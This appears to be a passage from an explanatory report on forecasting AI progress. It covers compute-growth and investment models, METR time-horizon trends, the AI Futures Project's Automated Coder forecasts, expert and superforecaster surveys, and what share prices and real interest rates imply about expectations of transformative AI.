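The $25 trillion that Edelman and Ho cite as the best amount to invest in AI immediately comes from this model. It is about a quarter of the world's annual output, 25 times UBS's forecast for AI capital expenditure in 2026, and about 60 times the capital expenditure of the four largest cloud companies in 2025.

Part of the gap exists because the model counts every benefit, whoever receives it. If companies keep 20% of the gains and reduce their spending in proportion, the $25 trillion falls to $5 trillion. With Nordhaus's figure of 2.2%, it falls to $550 billion, less than companies are already spending. This scaling is crude because gains don't rise in proportion to spending, but it suggests that the small share companies keep could alone explain most of the gap.

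Uncertainty is another explanation. The investor in the model knows how much compute full automation takes, while real investors don't know whether more compute will achieve it. Suppose an investment of $25 trillion produces benefits worth $50 trillion if large-scale automation works and nothing if it doesn't. The investment gains $25 trillion if success is certain, but loses $5 trillion on average if the chance of success is 40%. If an investor facing those 40% odds can first spend $1 trillion to find out whether automation works, and invests the $25 trillion only if it does, the expected gain is $9 trillion. Spending in stages is therefore sensible even for someone who agrees with the rest of the model.

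There is also a physical limit, because an order for trillions of dollars of chips would mainly raise their price until new factories opened.

The model's weakest assumption is that investors know in advance what their money will achieve. The model is more useful for comparing scenarios, such as slower automation or a tax on compute, than for predicting next year's budgets.

### When compute growth slows

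In November 2025, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker asked the narrower question of how much progress in time horizons would slow if compute growth slowed. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, while compute also grew exponentially.

Whitfill and colleagues start with an equation in which the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

As before, A is the efficiency of methods and C is training compute. They make no assumption about the shape of F except that it is smooth. Writing g_Y, g_A and g_C for the growth rates of the three quantities, this gives

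g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A)

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

The second equation is the law of idea production from the previous section, with experimental compute as the only input to research. In the long run it gives g_A = (λ / β) × g_E, where g_E is the growth rate of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues argue that methods approach this rate within months because compute is growing so fast. If developers also divide their research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, both parts grow at the same rate g, and

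g_Y = γ × (1 + λ / β) × g

Between 2019 and 2025, g_Y and g were both roughly constant. That is possible only if γ was constant too, which makes F a power law. The growth rate of time horizons is then proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth would also halve the growth of time horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and cite a value of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so the multiplier is about 0.89. If compute quadruples every year, the time horizon grows about 3.4-fold a year and doubles every seven months, which matches the historical trend. If compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, the doubling time rises to about ten months.

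If γ is constant, each 1% increase in compute should lengthen time horizons by the same percentage among models trained with the same methods. Tests on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families broadly confirmed this. The fit improved when Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for models that had too little training text for their size, and a single value of γ then explained 95% of the variation within families. But they had only 30 data points and inferred many of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, so they don't regard the test as decisive.

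A curve that allows γ to fall as compute grows fitted slightly better, explaining 97% of the variation, and made the forecast delays longer. Under the slowdown studied, the forecast delay for week-long tasks was seven years with this curve, compared with two under the power law.

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from an OpenAI spending plan that journalists reported in September 2025. Under this plan, compute stays near its historical trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI would then reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth has slowed.

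Suppose the best model can complete 16-hour tasks with 50% reliability. Reaching tasks that take a work month, or 167 hours, requires log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings of task length. At a doubling time of four months, that takes about 14 months. If compute growth halves, the doubling time becomes eight months and the same progress takes about 27 months.

Adding researchers to the model changes the result only slightly. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, and Whitfill and colleagues calculate that if hiring continues at that pace, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. In the example, AI then takes about 25 months to reach one-month tasks.

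OpenAI's plans have since grown, from about $350 billion in press reports of the September 2025 plan to $856 billion of planned compute spending in the July 2026 presentation. The two totals may not cover the same years or costs. Even if they do, the increase has a limited effect on the forecast, because the model depends on growth rates. If OpenAI had 2.4 times as much research compute in 2030 as it had planned, and compute then grew at the same rate as before, its time horizon would be about 2.2 times as long, or just over one doubling. If each doubling took a year by then, one-month tasks would arrive about a year earlier than 2033, rather than four years earlier.

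### Does the proportionality hold?

Time horizons have grown faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates were about four months. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four makes growth 1.75 times as fast. For compute alone to explain this, a developer whose compute had been quadrupling every year would have needed to increase it more than elevenfold a year. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, and its research compute grew less.

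Reasoning models can account for part of the difference. If they were worth a one-off tenfold increase in compute, they multiplied time horizons by about 2.8, or one and a half doublings. Over 28 months, a four-month doubling time produces seven doublings, three more than a seven-month doubling time, so reasoning models would explain about half of the extra progress.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and compared the company's models on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the models' scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

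The model's inputs also include compute for experiments, so ruling out training compute doesn't rule out compute altogether. But Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose almost fivefold in a year, compared with about fourfold growth in its total compute spending since 2023. By the proportional rule, that difference speeds up progress by less than 20%, far short of 90%.

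The evidence has serious gaps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other developers are included. The most capable models in the data are also unreleased. The blogger Zvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos followed by progress at the old rate.

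Whitfill and colleagues state that their equations stop applying once AI labour, rather than compute, drives research. Even a firm result would therefore not refute them, but it would mean that this point may have arrived sooner than their forecast allowed for. The result also would not show how progress responds when compute slows, because that has not happened yet, and AI systems that do research also need chips.

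Time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that they are around 20 times as long on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's standard tasks, but only a half to a third as long on typical tasks inside AI companies. By this estimate, a model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of about 320 hours on the easily checked tasks but only five to eight hours on the company tasks. Reaching 167 hours on the company tasks would take 4.4 to 5 doublings instead of 3.4. At four months per doubling, that adds four to six months.

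Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and argues that the growth rate differs too. He says the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months is a short period, and one company's mix of tasks can change. But if his finding holds up, adding a few doublings isn't enough, and forecasts of real work need their own trend.

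### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The main milestone in its newer model is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) uses projections of compute and staff to calculate how fast software improves. In the model, improvement speeds up as AI takes over coding and then starts choosing experiments. This December 2025 version puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it assumes less help from AI before then.

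The group then moved its forecast dates earlier as evidence came in. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) called METR's time horizons the best single piece of evidence and noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year. It estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a pace that would put the Automated Coder in 2028.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project began using three separate measures to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs.

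The time-horizon method extends METR's trend to a task length that would amount to full automation. Nobody knows what that length is, or whether any finite length is enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of task length should take less time than the one before.

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group extends the trend in uplift minus 1. If the current uplift is u, the level needed is U, and uplift minus 1 doubles every T months, the milestone arrives in

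T × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, used a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That gives 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which means spring 2028.

The result depends heavily on the current uplift. It takes nine months with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and a doubling time of three and a half months, but nearly four years with an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as a lower bound, and his doubling time of five months. The surveys behind the doubling time are also rough. Anthropic employees' estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of two months, but the earlier survey covered heavy users of Claude Code and the later one concerned a much stronger model.

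The revenue method assumes that a leading developer's annualised revenue rises tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose the leader's annualised revenue is $70 billion and an Automated Coder corresponds to $700 billion. The index then has to rise by 15 points, which takes about a year at the current pace. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year, which means a tenfold increase would take 14 to 17 months.

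Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices, competition and how much compute a developer sets aside for customers. Anthropic's revenue growth fell sharply in the third quarter of 2026 while, according to METR's figures, its research was speeding up. A forecaster relying on revenue alone could have wrongly concluded that the research was slowing down.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. The agreement is fairly weak evidence, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced them, and Eli Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs. Lifland expected data shortages to delay the milestone somewhat.

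The METR report then changed the forecasts more than any of these methods had. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The figure follows from METR's two estimates, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

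Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast requires making staff much more than 1.7 times as productive. If physical compute quadruples each year while methods become three times as efficient, methods supply 44% of the growth in effective compute. With compute growth unchanged, methods would have to improve 2.6 times as fast to make total progress 1.7 times as fast. If labour has a weight of two thirds in research, that takes about four times as much research labour. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive, which would make total progress nearly three times as fast by the same calculation. The measured acceleration is smaller, so either the employees overestimate the gain or it has not yet reached the models METR tested.

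The group now thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. It defines this as AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group used several methods to reach this view.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent progress in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
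| Uplift for each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Employees' reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date is also the most fragile, because Lifland and colleagues got it by keeping only the small fraction of the model's simulations that matched one uncertain measurement. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because the remaining simulations were growing more slowly. If the true acceleration is the 1.4 that Lorica mentions and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI's contribution is only about 1.3-fold, which would have been much less unlikely under the model.

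These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down. They also assume that recent trends continue, and about a year of data is weak evidence for that. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers the update a move in the right direction, but he puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50% and warns that small errors in the rate of acceleration can shift the date a lot.

### How the models treat a spending freeze

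The models' forecasts differ widely if investors stop raising their budgets. Suppose spending had been growing 1.7-fold a year and compute per dollar 1.45-fold, so that compute grew about 2.5-fold. If spending then stays flat, compute grows only 1.45-fold a year. In Cotra's framework, algorithms improve independently of compute. If they triple in efficiency each year, the growth rate of effective compute falls by about 27%. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithms slow down along with compute, and time-horizon growth falls by about 59%.

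The AI Futures model could give results above or below these figures, depending on how well AI researchers can make up for missing experiments. A GATE user can't freeze spending directly, because spending is an output of the model. The user has to change something else that makes investment less attractive.

| Model | Spending | Bottlenecks | Feedback from better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Doubles every two years up to 1% of American GDP | Compute needed for training | None |
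| Davidson, 2023 | Rises faster once AI becomes valuable | Tasks that AI can't yet do | Speeds up algorithms, chips and investment |
| *GATE*, 2025 | Chosen to give the best consumption over time | Tasks that AI can't yet do, and the extra cost of expanding quickly | Higher output pays for more compute and research |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Follows OpenAI's plan | Compute for training and experiments | None |
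| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Follows a compute path set in advance | Experiments, coding, research taste and training time | Speeds up software research, but not chip production |

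## How expert surveys, forecasting panels and markets weigh money against bottlenecks

Forecasting models differ widely on how much AI progress would slow if spending stopped growing. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. It asked respondents how much slower progress would have been over the past decade if only half as much of some input had been available. The five inputs were funding, the fall in the cost of computing, researchers' effort, work on training data, and progress in algorithms.

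### Halving the inputs

Respondents thought a slower fall in computing costs would have reduced progress the most. Funding and data came next, and researchers' effort and algorithms came last. But the differences were fairly small, and respondents thought all five inputs had contributed substantially. Grace and colleagues take this as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of progress. They also suspect some people misunderstood the question, because surprisingly many answered 0% or 100%.

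The ranking is hard to interpret because the question described a much larger cut for computing than for funding. Funding was halved, but for computing the scenario was that costs fell half as far on a logarithmic scale. If a dollar actually bought 100 times as much computing power at the end of the decade as at the start, it would have bought only 10 times as much in that scenario, a 90% cut in computing power per dollar.

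Suppose training compute grew fourfold a year, with 1.4-fold growth in compute per dollar, and methods became three times as efficient each year. If progress is proportional to the logarithm of effective compute, halving each input for ten years would have roughly the following effects.

| Change | Lost progress |
|---|---|
| Methods improve 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold | 22% |
| Spending grows 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.9-fold | 21% |
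| Compute per dollar grows 1.2-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold | 7% |
| Developers have half as much money every year | 3% |

Forecasts of AI progress depend more on the change in the second row than on the one in the last row, which researchers were asked about. When effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a developer with half the money is only about three months behind, while one whose spending grows half as fast falls further behind every year. Even if less money for experiments also slows the improvement of methods, the loss in the last row rises only to about 6%.

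The calculation also ranks algorithms first, whereas the surveyed researchers ranked them near the bottom. The calculation may be too narrow, because it leaves out research groups that would not have existed with half the funding. The researchers also worked on many kinds of AI, not only large language models. Their answers are good evidence that researchers think money matters, but they don't reliably show how much it matters.

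In the survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), about 51% of participants thought unlimited computing power would at least double the rate of progress, so nearly half expected a smaller gain. We would expect this if chips can't easily replace researchers.

### When researchers expect human-level AI

AI Impacts published the results of its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about 10% of the people invited responded. Researchers at frontier developers are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds respondents.

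Survey respondents estimated when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. A separate question covered every occupation. The table gives the years by which respondents as a group saw a 50% chance of each.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The two questions seem to describe almost the same event, yet the answers in the latest survey are 56 years apart. Another change of wording doubled the estimate in 2023. Researchers who named the year in which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task put it 17 years away, while the probabilities that others gave for fixed years implied a date 34 years away. By comparison, the slowdown in compute growth that Whitfill and colleagues studied delayed month-long tasks by four years. The surveys are therefore too imprecise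 to show how a change in investment would affect the date.

Expert surveys are more useful for tracking changes in opinion. The forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Corporate investment in AI was well below its 2021 peak at the time, so researchers were probably reacting to what the new systems could do rather than to the level of investment.

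### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions). The panel began in June 2025, and experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about AGI for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a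 system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which experts gave an 80% chance. On that assumption they gave a 50% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2065, or 40% and 60% overall, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These overall figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

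Asking experts to predict what other panellists will say can also cause confusion. In an earlier survey, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that a "rapid progress" scenario best matched the state of AI. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after criticism. The two differ because an expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

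The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons imply a sharp slowdown after 2026. When the survey began, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a doubling about every seven months, but gave only an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so on these forecasts each doubling after 2026 would take roughly three years. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, which still implies a doubling time of well over a year.

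Some experts may have expected shortages of chips, power or data to slow progress, while others may simply have been cautious about a more distant date. The early evidence favours a faster pace. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results at 3 hours and 6 minutes. At a seven-month doubling time, models would reach eight-hour tasks about ten months later.

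Panellists have also raised their estimates of how much AI will matter. The institute asked them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity and level 9 a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

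### How earlier forecasts fared

In 2022 the institute brought together 169 people for a forecasting tournament on risks to humanity. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on the 38 shorter-term questions settled by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Superforecasters expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

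Experts have also overestimated how fast computing power would grow. When the 2019 survey's participants answered, the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every three and a half months, and they gave a better than 75% chance that this would continue for ten years. That rate is more than tenfold growth a year, while actual growth since then has been closer to fourfold. Over eight years, tenfold annual growth multiplies compute by 100 million, and fourfold growth by about 65,000.

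AI systems improved faster than many experts expected, even though growth in computing power fell far short of one of their forecasts. One explanation is that they underestimated how much methods would improve, which was also the main error in Cotra's forecast. This is a reason to doubt forecasts of a long delay that are based only on lower spending. It doesn't show that progress would continue through a real slowdown in compute growth, because fourfold growth is still very fast.

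Cunningham and colleagues report that in August 2025, experts and superforecasters gave an 8–20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, which would fit three years of progress at the old rate into one. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. That is less than a tripling, but more than two years of the forecast period remained.

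### Plateau or acceleration

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large group of experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, considers three paths for AI progress to 2030 plausible. Progress could slow or level off because of shortages of inputs such as data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems speed up AI research. Economic returns affect which path is likely, because developers can keep raising their spending only while investors expect to earn it back.

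The report's range includes the views of several people who interpret the same spending figures differently. Toby Ord expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects it to accelerate. Both think more computing power has produced better systems, but they disagree about whether AI can do enough of the research to make up for the rising cost of each further improvement.

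Suppose compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year. If methods still triple in efficiency each year, effective compute grows sixfold instead of twelvefold, much as Ord would expect. To keep it growing twelvefold, methods would have to improve sixfold a year, about 1.6 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. METR's figures for Anthropic imply an even larger gain, but they come from a period when compute was growing quickly. AI researchers might not be able to sustain that pace with fewer new chips for experiments.

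*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) is closer to Amodei's view. It argues that AI systems are on track to automate most AI R&D within a few years, which could compress years of advances into months. Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey were less sure. Their median estimate of the chance that such a feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster was 41–60%. They gave only a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of machines becoming able to do every task.

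*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) projects how fast the amount of research AI can do would grow once it matches human researchers. In the conservative scenario, power shortages stop training runs from growing and AI doesn't speed up its own development, but the amount still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million times in a decade. In the aggressive scenario, training runs keep growing and AI does speed up its own development, and the amount grows 25-fold a year. Even the conservative scenario assumes that methods become 2.5 times as efficient each year while training runs stay the same size. That may be too optimistic if the most important methods bring gains only in larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest.

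Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, disagrees with Amodei's more basic expectation that systems built on today's methods will become capable of nearly all intellectual work. He thinks language models are the wrong path to human-level intelligence because they don't learn how the physical world works in the way that people and animals do. If he is right, spending more on them will buy better language models but never a general replacement for human thinking.

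LeCun and Ord both doubt that current trends will continue, but for different reasons. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, Ord's concern about cost would matter much less, but LeCun's objection would remain. Evidence from coding can't settle LeCun's objection because a computer can check so much of the work. Progress in robotics, or in jobs where feedback takes months, would test it better.

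Many researchers share some of LeCun's doubts. In an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers, 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough and 19.4% thought current methods were enough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Yet 66% thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% must have held both views. The sample is small, but it suggests that some researchers think a breakthrough is necessary and still expect it soon, perhaps because so much money is being spent on looking for one.

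The writer Scott Alexander gives weight to both speed-ups and bottlenecks in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He puts the chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He writes that progress could come sooner if AI speeds up its own development, or later if a worldwide compute shortage around 2028 matters more than he expects. He calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his model, because nobody knows what happens when research talent is far more plentiful than computing power. AI Futures Project puts more weight on the speed-up and expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

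### What share prices show

Investors back their forecasts with money, but a share price is a forecast of profits rather than of capability. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price. Investors who want a return of 10% a year, without dividends, need the company to be worth $2.4 trillion after five years. If its profits then grow by 4% a year forever, they have to start at about $145 billion a year, since

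value = next year's profit / (required return − growth)

That is four times Anthropic's revenue for the twelve months to September 2026, but small compared with the world's wages. If wages come to $50 trillion a year and AI companies keep 20% of what customers save, AI would need to take over only about 1.5% of paid work to produce $145 billion of profit. Other AI companies need profits too, but an investor can pay $83 for an Anthropic share without expecting anything close to AGI.

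Capital expenditure is even weaker evidence about the distant future. If Amazon's servers earn back their cost as quickly as Jassy says, buying one in 2026 is mainly a bet on what customers will pay until about 2029. Buildings and contracts that run into the 2040s are longer bets, but companies could also use them for less advanced AI.

Share prices could also look too low to someone who expects AGI soon. Alexander gives only a 50% chance that AI will do half of all knowledge work within ten years of being able to do 90% of it. If adoption takes that long, competition might push down the price of AI services before most of the revenue arrives. So neither rising AI shares nor the debate over a bubble can settle how capable AI will become.

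*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) suggests comparing different kinds of company instead. If investors expected AGI, businesses it could replace should lose value, while suppliers of chips, electricity and other things it needs should gain. Chipmakers' shares rose much faster than those of the big cloud companies in 2026, but that would also happen in an ordinary boom in which chips were scarce.

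### What interest rates show

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed a broader test in their 2024 paper on transformative AI, existential risk and real interest rates, which are interest rates adjusted for inflation. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. If they expect AI to kill them, they also have less reason to save. Real rates should therefore rise whether investors expect the technology to go very well or very badly.

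The standard formula is

r = ρ + θ × g + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption and δ is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that makes savings worthless. The number θ measures how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of catastrophe, the rate is 3%. If people become certain that growth will be 10%, the rate rises to 11%.

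Uncertainty makes the effect much smaller. Someone who lends money for T years, and sees a chance p that repayment will be nearly worthless to them because they are either dead or extremely rich, should ask for an extra yearly return of about

−ln(1 − p) / T

| Chance of transformation before repayment | Extra return on a 10-year loan | Extra return on a 30-year loan |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 percentage points | 0.4 points |
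| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

In 2025 the American government could borrow for ten years at a real rate of roughly 2%. Most bond investors therefore probably didn't see an even chance of a transformation within ten years, because that belief alone should have added almost seven percentage points to the rate. But we can't rule out that they saw a 10% chance, which would have added only about one point. An effect that small is easy to confuse with the effects of changes in central bank policy or government borrowing.

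Even the stronger conclusion is open to several objections. Traders who think rates are too low can bet against long-term government bonds, but they may lose money for years before they are proved right. Their winnings would also matter little to them if AI made everyone rich, and not at all if it killed everyone. So a few well-informed traders may not be able to correct the price.

The formula also treats the whole economy as one person. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down. If most of the gains go to a few owners, most savers can't expect to become much richer. A rise in rates would also be ambiguous, because heavy borrowing to build data centres could push rates up even if the AI turned out to be fairly ordinary.

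In a 2025 paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi compared American bond yields before and after major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields, including those on inflation-protected bonds, typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means investors either lowered their expectations of growth or came to see extreme outcomes, whether extinction or enormous wealth, as less likely.

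The result doesn't show that investors thought AI had become less capable. A good model can disappoint people who expected a better one, and a smooth release may reduce fears of disaster. The study also covers only a few releases over two years, and other economic news moved bond prices during the same weeks. It is better evidence against the idea that each new model made bond investors expect explosive economic growth than it is about how quickly AI will progress.
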